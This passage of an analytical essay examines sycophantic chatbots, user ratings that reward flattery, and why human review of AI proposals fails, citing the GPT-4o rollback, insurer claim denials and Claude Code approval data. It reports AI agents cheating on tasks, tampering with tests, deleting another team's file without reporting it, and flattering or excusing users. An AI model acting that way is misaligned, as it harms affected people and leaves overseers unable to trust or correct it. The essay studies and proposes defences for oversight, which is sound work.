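| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Would use it again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Willingness to repair covered apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In the live chats, affirmation lowered this willingness by about 10% and raised people's sense of being right by about 25%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

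Neither a warm tone nor the supposed source changed these judgements. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Similarly, disclosing the source of dishonest advice in the die-roll task did not change its influence.

The last four rows matter most for training. People gave higher ratings to the answers that left them less willing to apologise, and they wanted more of those answers. A developer who saw only the ratings would conclude that the affirming chatbot was the better product.

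### Validation or wrongdoing

These experiments had no neutral condition, so we can't tell whether affirmation made people more stubborn or criticism made them humbler. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because participants often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. In another, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot for three weeks or used none. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views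 than users of one that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one.

If anything, this suggests that criticism influenced people more than affirmation did, the reverse of the asymmetry. The comparison is loose, because blaming someone else differs from feeling in the right, and most of the three-week conversations may not have involved any wrongdoing. Affirmation had other drawbacks, though. After three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

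People like validation. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbot styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to praise its objectivity.

More flattery does not always earn more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each of 398 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss politics or get feedback on emails. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version instructed to be objective was accurate 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than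 the ordinary one, and the quality of their finished emails did not differ detectably. With about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed small differences. Even so, raters may penalize disagreement more than they reward extra flattery, in which case the loop would slow down once a model has stopped disagreeing.

Some users also resent flattery when they recognise it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who found its constant approval annoying and stopped trusting its evaluations, and others who felt it had helped their mental health.

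None of this research shows that people prefer harmful suggestions to beneficial ones of equal quality. A sycophantic chatbot would also encourage a user who had already decided to apologise, and she would probably like that answer too. In the conflicts Cheng and colleagues tested, the harmful answer was also pleasant, just as the dishonest advice in the die-roll task was also profitable.

To test whether people like validation in general or value an excuse in particular, researchers could recruit people who plan to apologise and people who plan not to. Each person would receive an answer that supports their plan, opposes it or stays neutral, with all answers equally warm and well argued. Both groups should rate support equally highly if people simply like validation, but those who plan not to apologise should rate it higher if people particularly value an excuse. Strangers could then rate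 the same answers to show how much of the preference comes from judging advice about one's own conduct.

### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used a language model to find conversations that could disempower users, meaning distort their beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, which develops Claude, puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Users mostly asked for these answers, with questions such as whether they were wrong or what to say to a partner.

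The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Potentially disempowering conversations of all three types received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. But ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it.

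Part of this reversal comes from the method. Sharma and colleagues often identified such cases by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are likely to rate it badly. The researchers would have missed people who followed the advice and were content, or who never came back to complain. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer.

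Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them were an exception and still rated their conversations favourably. If Claude has persuaded someone that her neighbours are spying on her, she has no reason to feel misled.

Users' high ratings of disempowering answers do not necessarily carry over into a trained model. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and picked the ones that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. That may have offset users' preference for disempowering answers, but it did not make the reward model disfavour them.

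### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal to its training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's early assessment is that the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, together with several other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because the changes were introduced together, the effect of the thumbs signal alone is unknown.

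User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. The company trusted the users' response and launched the update.

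The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user tests look good.

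The expert testers were overseers in the strict sense, and at least some of them noticed the problem. OpenAI overruled them because of ratings from people who had enjoyed the model's answers.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, which the answer itself has influenced. A chatbot can therefore earn a good rating by making a bad purchase sound like a good one.

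Researchers trained small Llama models to advise shoppers. Another AI model played the customer and gave feedback either right after the conversation or after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the resolution they needed. The models trained on immediate feedback claimed that products had features they lacked.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two models and rate it before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements.

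| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not distinguish the two models, though one misled its customers. A developer who asked for ratings again after the outcome would have seen the difference.

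Delayed ratings work here because bad advice harms the customer who gives the rating. When it harms someone else, waiting may not change the rating. A month later, the claims reviewer who skipped the medical file has still saved an hour, and she never learns that the refusal was wrong unless the claimant appeals. A participant who lied about a die roll still has the money. A delay also would not have helped the Claude users who went on believing something false. For self-serving suggestions, the later rating has to include what happened to the other person, or come from that person.

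### Bringing in the people outside the conversation

Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, try to represent people other than the user in training. A model lists who else an answer would affect and simulates whether each of them would accept it. If a user asks whether he can let an AI write his reviews of conference papers, the list includes the papers' authors. The researchers then train the model to prefer answers that everyone accepts over answers that anyone vetoes.

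This cut endorsement of harmful plans from 34.4% to 3.4%. In conflicts where Reddit readers had judged the user wrong, the share of answers siding with the user fell from 75.0% to 34.1%. The other people are only the model's guesses, so the method can miss someone whose interests the model leaves out. A simulated claimant would presumably veto a suggestion to skip his medical file, but only if the model included him.

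Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct correction that subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. If the excuse in the wedding example counts as such an answer, the penalty would be ln(1.5), or about 0.41, which exactly cancels the raters' preference. The model would then still excuse the man 30% of the time, as it did before training. The correction also requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a model agrees through what it emphasizes or omits.

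Anthropic has largely taken users out of this part of the process. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, used an automatic grader, which found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. The company wrote artificial relationship problems based on such pushback, had Claude answer each one twice, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written principles. In a later test on difficult conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, because much else changed between the two models. People also still have to check the AI grader's work, and they should not be the users whose conversations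 it grades.

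## Where review of deployed systems is likely to fail first

If working overseers react to AI proposals as people did in the experiments, their review should fail in some places before others. The evidence comes mostly from people doing real work, including doctors at health insurers and software developers who supervise AI agents. Nobody randomly assigned them to different incentives, so this evidence is better for showing that review failed than for explaining why.

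### Four conditions for early failure

Review is likely to fail first where approving a proposal saves the reviewer or her employer time or money, the harm falls on someone absent, the rule against the proposal is vague, and someone else can share the blame. The claims reviewer's case meets every condition except the vague rule, because her procedure plainly tells her to read the medical file. It would meet all four if the insurer changed the procedure to "consult the file where appropriate".

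Of these conditions, personal gain and vague instructions have the strongest experimental support. Support for shared blame is weaker, because no experiment shows that people count on the lighter punishment that selfish advice brings them. The effect of an absent victim is closer to a guess, because die-roll reports did not fall significantly when each lie cost another participant money.

Some simple arithmetic shows why absence could matter. Let b be the share of proposals that are bad, L the loss from approving a bad one, and c the cost of checking. If checking always reveals the problem, it is worthwhile when

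b × L > c

Suppose reading a file takes an hour of the reviewer's time, worth £30, and 3% of refusals are wrong, each costing the claimant £5,000. Reading a file then prevents an average loss of £150, five times what it costs. But if a wrong refusal would only lead to an unpleasant talk with her supervisor, which she would pay £200 to avoid, skipping the file saves her £30 at an expected cost to her of £6.

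### Explanations that need no gain

Other explanations predict that review will fail regardless of who benefits from the bad advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes research in which faulty automated advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions in flight simulations and radiologists to miss cancers. Neither group had an interest in the wrong answer, so automation bias explains these errors better than self-interest does.

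Review can also weaken when bad cases are rare. If only 0.5% of refusals were wrong, reading a file would save claimants £25 on average, which is less than the hour it takes costs. Even a reviewer who cared as much about the claimant as about herself might then stop reading.

The table gives a change that should reduce wrong approvals if each explanation is correct.

| Explanation | Wrong approvals should become less common when ... |
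|---|---|
| Self-interest | approving no longer saves the reviewer or her employer anything |
| Automation bias | the same proposal comes from a person |
| Fatigue | the reviewer has just had a break |
| Time pressure | she has more time for each case, even if she can't use it for anything else |
| Rarity | a larger share of the proposals she sees are bad |

Time pressure and self-interest are hard to separate at work. An insurer saves money by employing too few doctors, who then rush their reviews. The doctors gain nothing themselves, but their reviews fail in a way that benefits the insurer.

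Comparing errors in opposite directions would also help here. If reviewers miss more wrongful refusals than wrongful payments when both are equally common and equally hard to spot, financial incentives are probably part of the reason.

Even then, the reviewers may not have been looking for an excuse. An insurer has a reason to find out when it pays too much, but failures that cost an employer nothing last longest because nobody in charge needs to fix them. Suppose reviewers at first miss 20% of wrongful refusals and 20% of wrongful payments, and audits of payments then halve the number of wrongful payments they miss. They now miss 20% of wrongful refusals and 10% of wrongful payments, although they were never more motivated to catch one kind of error than the other.

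### Refusals at two American health insurers

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) that the insurer used a system called PxDx to flag claims where the treatment did not match those it accepted for the diagnosis. Company doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

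At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one doctor. Cigna also expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. The company replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology rather than AI, that it sped up payments, and that it denied nobody care because the review took place after treatment.

The case fits the prediction well. Cigna saved doctors' time as well as the cost of the claims, and the patients were absent and seldom complained. The doctors could regard the list of accepted treatments as company policy. Patients who sued Cigna in California relied partly on a state rule that insurers must investigate claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively, but how much a doctor has to read to meet that standard is very much open to dispute.

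It is less clear what the doctors gained, since the report does not establish that they earned more by refusing claims. In a 2024 ProPublica article, a former Cigna doctor who did other review work said managers tracked how fast doctors closed cases and threatened to fire her for being slow. Cigna said its doctors are not allowed to rubber-stamp refusals that nurses recommend. Automation bias and fatigue explain little about PxDx, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case hardly forms a judgement that either could distort.

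At naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, targets mattered more than speed. The algorithm nH Predict estimated how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. Ross and Herman reported in STAT in 2023 that managers told staff to keep stays within 3% of the algorithm's predictions and later narrowed the margin to 1%. Over 500 predicted days of care, a 1% margin leaves five extra days to share among all the patients who recover more slowly than predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said the tool only guided staff and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria.

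Following the algorithm protected an employee's job, so more time, rest or scepticism would not have solved this problem. An employee who read the whole file and concluded that a patient needed another week would still have moved further from the target. This makes naviHealth the best real case for the prediction, although the pressure was much cruder than a tempting suggestion. The account also relies on internal documents and former employees.

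Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that appeals overturned more than 90% of the refusals that patients contested, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. We can't infer from these figures how many refusals were wrong overall, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. In March 2025, a judge in California allowed part of the case against Cigna to continue. Neither judge decided whether the refusals were justified.

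Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, so an algorithm alone cannot refuse care. That requirement would have changed little at Cigna, where licensed doctors already signed the refusals. An Arizona law, effective July 2026, goes further and requires the reviewing doctor to exercise independent judgement on each refusal.

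Both cases became public because patients suffered while a company saved money. Reporters have less reason to investigate reviewers who carelessly approve payments, so these cases can't show that review fails more often when the employer benefits.

### Failures where nobody gained

AI agents that ask permission before they act provide much more data. In its manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

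A high approval rate does not by itself show that review is failing, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1% were dangerous. In-Mind points out that refusing more would not necessarily help, because people who work with a system more accurate than they are often overrule correct advice and do worse than the system alone.

A better measure is how often people stop a command that is certainly dangerous. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

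Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks commands in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It missed six of the 143 commands that the testers refused. Adding human review would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers gained only a few seconds by approving the dangerous command. They also had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, so developers might be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells an agent that gets more done when it doesn't have to wait for approval.

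Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and used a model to grade the severity of any harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is imperfect because users chose their own mode and only flagged sessions counted. But a developer who approves the deletion of her own company's data does not profit from it, so review can fail badly even when the person who approves the action is among those it harms.

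### Fatigue, rarity or convenience

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain this decline, but so could the rarity of dangerous commands. Suppose a tester initially expects one dangerous command in 20 and gives that guess as much weight as 20 observed requests. After 50 safe requests, she should expect one in 70. She would then have good reason to pay less attention, even if she weren't tired. A break halfway through the session would distinguish between the two explanations.

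Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Automation bias alone would lead them to accept plans as readily as commands. A bad plan can waste hours of the user's time, and plans probably need changes more often than commands do, so checking them is worthwhile. But users often reject a plan just to ask for a different approach, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't prove that they are good at noticing danger.

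Self-interest is easier to see in users' settings, where many users chose convenience over review. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain kinds of command without asking, and nearly all of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off. Users changed these settings deliberately, so momentary inattention can't explain the changes, although earlier fatigue may have prompted them.

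The prediction also implies that reviewers would be least careful when other people bear the risk, but the one relevant example suggests otherwise. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding because he doesn't want to keep clicking "approve". When the agent's work affects other teams, he goes back to reviewing each action himself. Unlike insurance patients, few of whom appeal, his colleagues can complain to him. Reviewers may be least careful when the people at risk are unlikely to find out or object, rather than whenever those people are absent.

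Vague instructions, by contrast, can lead to false approvals even when the reviewer has no self-interest. The classifier gains nothing by approving, yet in an earlier test it let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of code changes does not clearly authorise overwriting its history.

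### How developers decide what to check

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who supervise software agents. Twelve worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits, dividing the work into small tasks and agreeing on a plan. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly.

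They then relied on shortcuts to check the results. Some treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and some accepted code if it passed its tests. Others skimmed summaries and file changes for anything odd. When the work lay outside their expertise, several simply trusted the agent. One had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier.

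Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more output than anyone can read. An agent's code is harder for developers to understand than their own, and each correction can change several files, so they have to review everything again. Developers can take these shortcuts without a selfish motive, though saving effort is part of the appeal.

How carefully developers checked also depended on who relied on the work. One read every line of code for a larger system because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how it worked. Another let the agent run freely on demonstrations whose design hardly mattered. This fits the idea that accountability makes people review more carefully, but the developers could just as well have been responding to the stakes, since a faulty demonstration does little damage. We also can't tell from interviews how many errors either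 developer missed.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human review of deployed agents gets worse over time. Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than people can assess them, so users start approving quickly and lose track of what the agent is doing. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skills they need to judge it. If developers then train new agents on these quick approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that users check even less carefully.

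The evidence is good for some steps of this argument and weak for others. The decline among Anthropic's testers shows how quickly approval can become routine, but it took place within a single session and is not evidence of lasting loss of skill. For evidence of lasting loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other uses of automation and AI, and on users' reports about themselves. They predict failure even if nobody gains, and see personal gain as an added danger.

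### How often agents cheat

How often a reviewer meets a bad proposal depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other extreme, cheated in 62.8%.

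Cheating is common in other tests too. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

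A reviewer who approves individual actions sees far fewer bad requests than these rates suggest. Suppose an agent asks for 50 approvals in each run, and each run with cheating contains one bad request. If the agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, one request in 6,250 is bad. If it cheats in 62.8%, about one in 80 is. At the lower rate, a reviewer could work for weeks without seeing a bad request, and attention should weaken most when they are that rare. At the higher rate, a reviewer would see them often enough to stay suspicious.

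The agent that cheats more often is still less safe. Even if its reviewer caught 90% of its bad requests and the other agent's reviewer caught none, about 63 of every 1,000 of its runs would include successful cheating, compared with eight for the other agent. An agent that rarely cheats does less harm in total, but human review is less useful against the harm that remains.

Gray Swan's rates also don't carry over directly to ordinary work, where opportunities to cheat may be more or less common than in its scenarios. Some cheating never appears in a permission request. In an example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A user who checked only the amount of free space would have been satisfied.

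The developers' shortcuts catch honest mistakes much better than cheating. A passing test is good evidence of correct code only if the agent hasn't tampered with the test, and a plan is a good guide to what the agent did only if the agent followed it. The user also has little reason to look further when the task appears finished and any harm falls on another team.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this at every decision.

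The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in Annex III. That list includes hiring, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for health insurance. It does not mention private insurers' handling of claims, so the claims reviewer's system might not fall under Article 14.

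For the systems it covers, Article 14 does not address what overseers gain by approving. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention pay or productivity targets. An employer could warn its reviewers about automation bias, give them a working override button and still pay them for each case they close. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to read a file, but it would be harder to argue that it rules out a target like naviHealth's, which penalised staff for disagreeing with the algorithm however long they had spent on the case.

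## Testing reviewers and reducing the effect

An employer can find out which bad proposals its reviewers let through before those proposals do any damage. Security specialists call this red-teaming, which means probing your own organisation's defences for weak points before someone else finds them. To red-team human review, testers mix seeded cases, whose right answers they already know, into a reviewer's ordinary work. The test is defensive and needs no specially persuasive messages, because it is meant to show when review fails so that the employer can change the pay, procedure or approval screen.

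The best evidence on seeded cases comes from airport security officers at work. The evidence on remedies comes mostly from online participants, and hardly any of it concerns people who benefit from approving an AI system's proposals.

### Cases with known answers

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise organisations to mix invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses into the requests that reviewers approve or reject. Testers know the right answer to an invented case because they wrote it. For a real past case, they can have someone judge it with plenty of time, then compare that judgement with those reviewers make under their normal workload.

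*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, has planted failures in records of agents' work to test the automated monitors in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. Nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the cases such monitors escalate. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands came close, but it used recruited testers.

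Good seeded cases are hard to make, partly because missing an error counts as a reviewer's failure only if the reviewer could have detected it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed 12 experts an AI system's scores for teaching videos after changing some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly doubted 10% of the accurate scores. The researchers discarded eight of their original 34 errors, mainly because experts disagreed about the right score or could not have verified it from the video.

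### Fake threats in airport baggage

Many airports have used seeded cases for years. A system called threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake image, so the test does not replace the real check.

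In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake threats had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the real item in a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so an employer can use the scores to compare screeners but shouldn't treat them as the share of real items caught.

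Some of the fakes are easy to recognise. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 test images. About a third of the images appeared to contain visible flaws or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A claims reviewer who learned to recognise seeded files could be strict with those and careless with real claims. Adapting the seeded files from real past claims would make them harder to recognise.

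### Separating the broken rule from the reviewer's gain

Airport security tests measure whether screeners notice threats. Screeners gain little by letting a bomb through, so the tests can't show whether personal gain makes people approve things they should reject. A test for that weakness has to vary both whether a proposal follows the rules and whether approving it leaves the reviewer better or worse off. For claims reviewers, the four kinds of case could look like this.

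| | Approval saves the reviewer time | Approval costs the reviewer time |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the procedure | Pay a small claim that the procedure exempts from a file check | Read the full file because two records conflict |
| Breaks the procedure | Refuse a claim without reading the medical file | Request and read private records that the procedure puts off limits |

She should approve everything in the top row and reject everything in the bottom row. Automation bias would lead her to approve rule-breaking proposals about equally often whether or not they save her time, whereas personal gain would lead her to approve more of those that do. If she also approves more of the proper proposals that save time, that would suggest she likes short cuts in general, not improper ones in particular. The die-roll experiments could not separate these possibilities, because the dishonest advice was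 always the profitable advice.

The comparison is fair only if the rule-breaking proposals in both columns are equally easy to recognise. One solution is to use the same proposal in both columns and randomly vary the gain. For example, an hour saved would count towards the daily target for some reviewers but not others. Testers should also word the recommendations plainly and identically, and present the cases in random order, because a run of rejections may influence the next decision.

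This design measures the effect of the reviewer's gain. To also measure the effect of the AI's suggestion, testers would need to present some of the same cases without one. Those cases would provide the baseline needed to test whether harmful suggestions influence reviewers more than beneficial ones.

### Why obvious errors reveal too little

A simpler test that planted only blatant mistakes, such as a refusal addressed to the wrong patient, would leave out the doubtful cases, where self-interest is most likely to matter. Financial advisers who stood to earn a commission favoured the worse investment mainly when the risks were debatable. Nobody gains from a letter to the wrong patient, and there is no good reason to approve one. Reviewers would catch nearly all the planted mistakes, and the employer would conclude that its oversight worked.

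Easy tests also fail to distinguish between reviewers. At the airport, the average score rose over the four years, possibly because screeners improved or became familiar with the images. As more screeners approached the maximum score, the number of test images needed to tell them apart with the same reliability rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate nears 90%.

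A test made up only of bad proposals has a different flaw, because a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. The airport system has the same flaw because it records how many fake threats screeners catch but not how often they wrongly suspect a harmless bag. Testers therefore need the approval rates for both good and bad proposals.

### Telling cases apart and being ready to approve

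Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for signs of trouble among many harmless signals. Signal detection theory separates two reasons a reviewer might approve a bad proposal. She may be unable to tell it from a good one, or she may see the difference but still be too ready to approve.

Let a be the share of good proposals she approves and b the share of bad ones. The function z turns each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Her sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are then

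d′ = z(a) − z(b)

c = −½ × [z(a) + z(b)]

A sensitivity of zero means the reviewer can't tell good proposals from bad ones. A negative criterion means she leans towards approval, and a positive one means she leans towards rejection.

Suppose that a group of claims reviewers produces these invented results.

| | Good approved | Bad approved | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without personal benefit | 90% | 20% | 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 | −0.22 |
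| With personal benefit | 95% | 35% | 1.64 + 0.39 = 2.03 | −0.63 |

When the reviewers stand to gain, their sensitivity hardly changes, so they can still tell the proposals apart almost as well. But they approve both kinds more readily.

With the benefit, approval rose by 15 percentage points for bad proposals and 5 for good ones, but approval of good proposals had little room to rise. On the bell-curve scale, the two increases are much closer, at 0.46 and 0.36.

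The choice of remedy depends on whether the reviewers' sensitivity or their criterion has changed. If training raised their sensitivity from 2.03 to 2.5 but left their criterion at −0.63, they would still approve about 27% of bad proposals. If the insurer removed the benefit and the criterion returned to −0.22, they would approve about 21%, even without a gain in sensitivity. Raising sensitivity would work better for reviewers who had stopped looking closely, because their sensitivity would have fallen. Better information or more time might restore it.

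An experiment with real reviewers illustrates how information can change both measures. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each approve or deny 12 actions by an AI agent. Half of the actions violated the user's instructions, and some of these violations were visible only in earlier steps. For example, the user had asked the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had built the attachment from the raw invoices.

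With an ordinary approval prompt, volunteers approved 92% of the permitted actions and 55% of the violations. With a screen that restated the user's instructions and summarised the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved 86% of the permitted actions and 24% of the violations. By the formulas above, sensitivity rose from 1.26 to 1.77 and the criterion moved from −0.75 to −0.19, so the volunteers became better at telling permitted actions from violations and less inclined to approve.

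Most of the improvement came from giving the volunteers more facts. A plain log with the same facts as the summary screen led to 32.5% wrong approvals, and the difference between the log and the summary screen could be due to chance. The volunteers had nothing to gain from a violation, so the experiment can't show whether better information would help when approval saves the reviewer an hour.

### How many judgements a test needs

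Suppose that an insurer wants to know whether personal benefit raises false approvals from 20% to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements needed in each cell of the two-by-two table is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

Checking whether the benefit affects bad proposals more than good ones would take more judgements, about 410 per cell with the approval rates in the invented example.

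These figures assume that each judgement comes from a different person. Ten judgements from one reviewer contain less information than one from each of ten reviewers, because a lenient reviewer tends to be lenient every time. If each reviewer supplies m judgements and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each reviewer makes ten judgements and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each cell needs about 550 judgements from 55 reviewers. Having every reviewer judge cases both with and without a benefit reduces the problem, because a reviewer's general leniency then affects both sides of the comparison. But reviewers may still differ in how strongly the benefit sways them, and some seeded cases will be harder than others. Hossain and colleagues allowed for such differences in their analysis instead of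 treating their 960 decisions as independent.

An insurer with 50 reviewers who each decide eight cases a day could collect 12 judgements a day by seeding 3% of cases, which is close to the airport's rate. Collecting 290 judgements for each of the four cells would take about 97 working days, even without the correction for repeated judgements.

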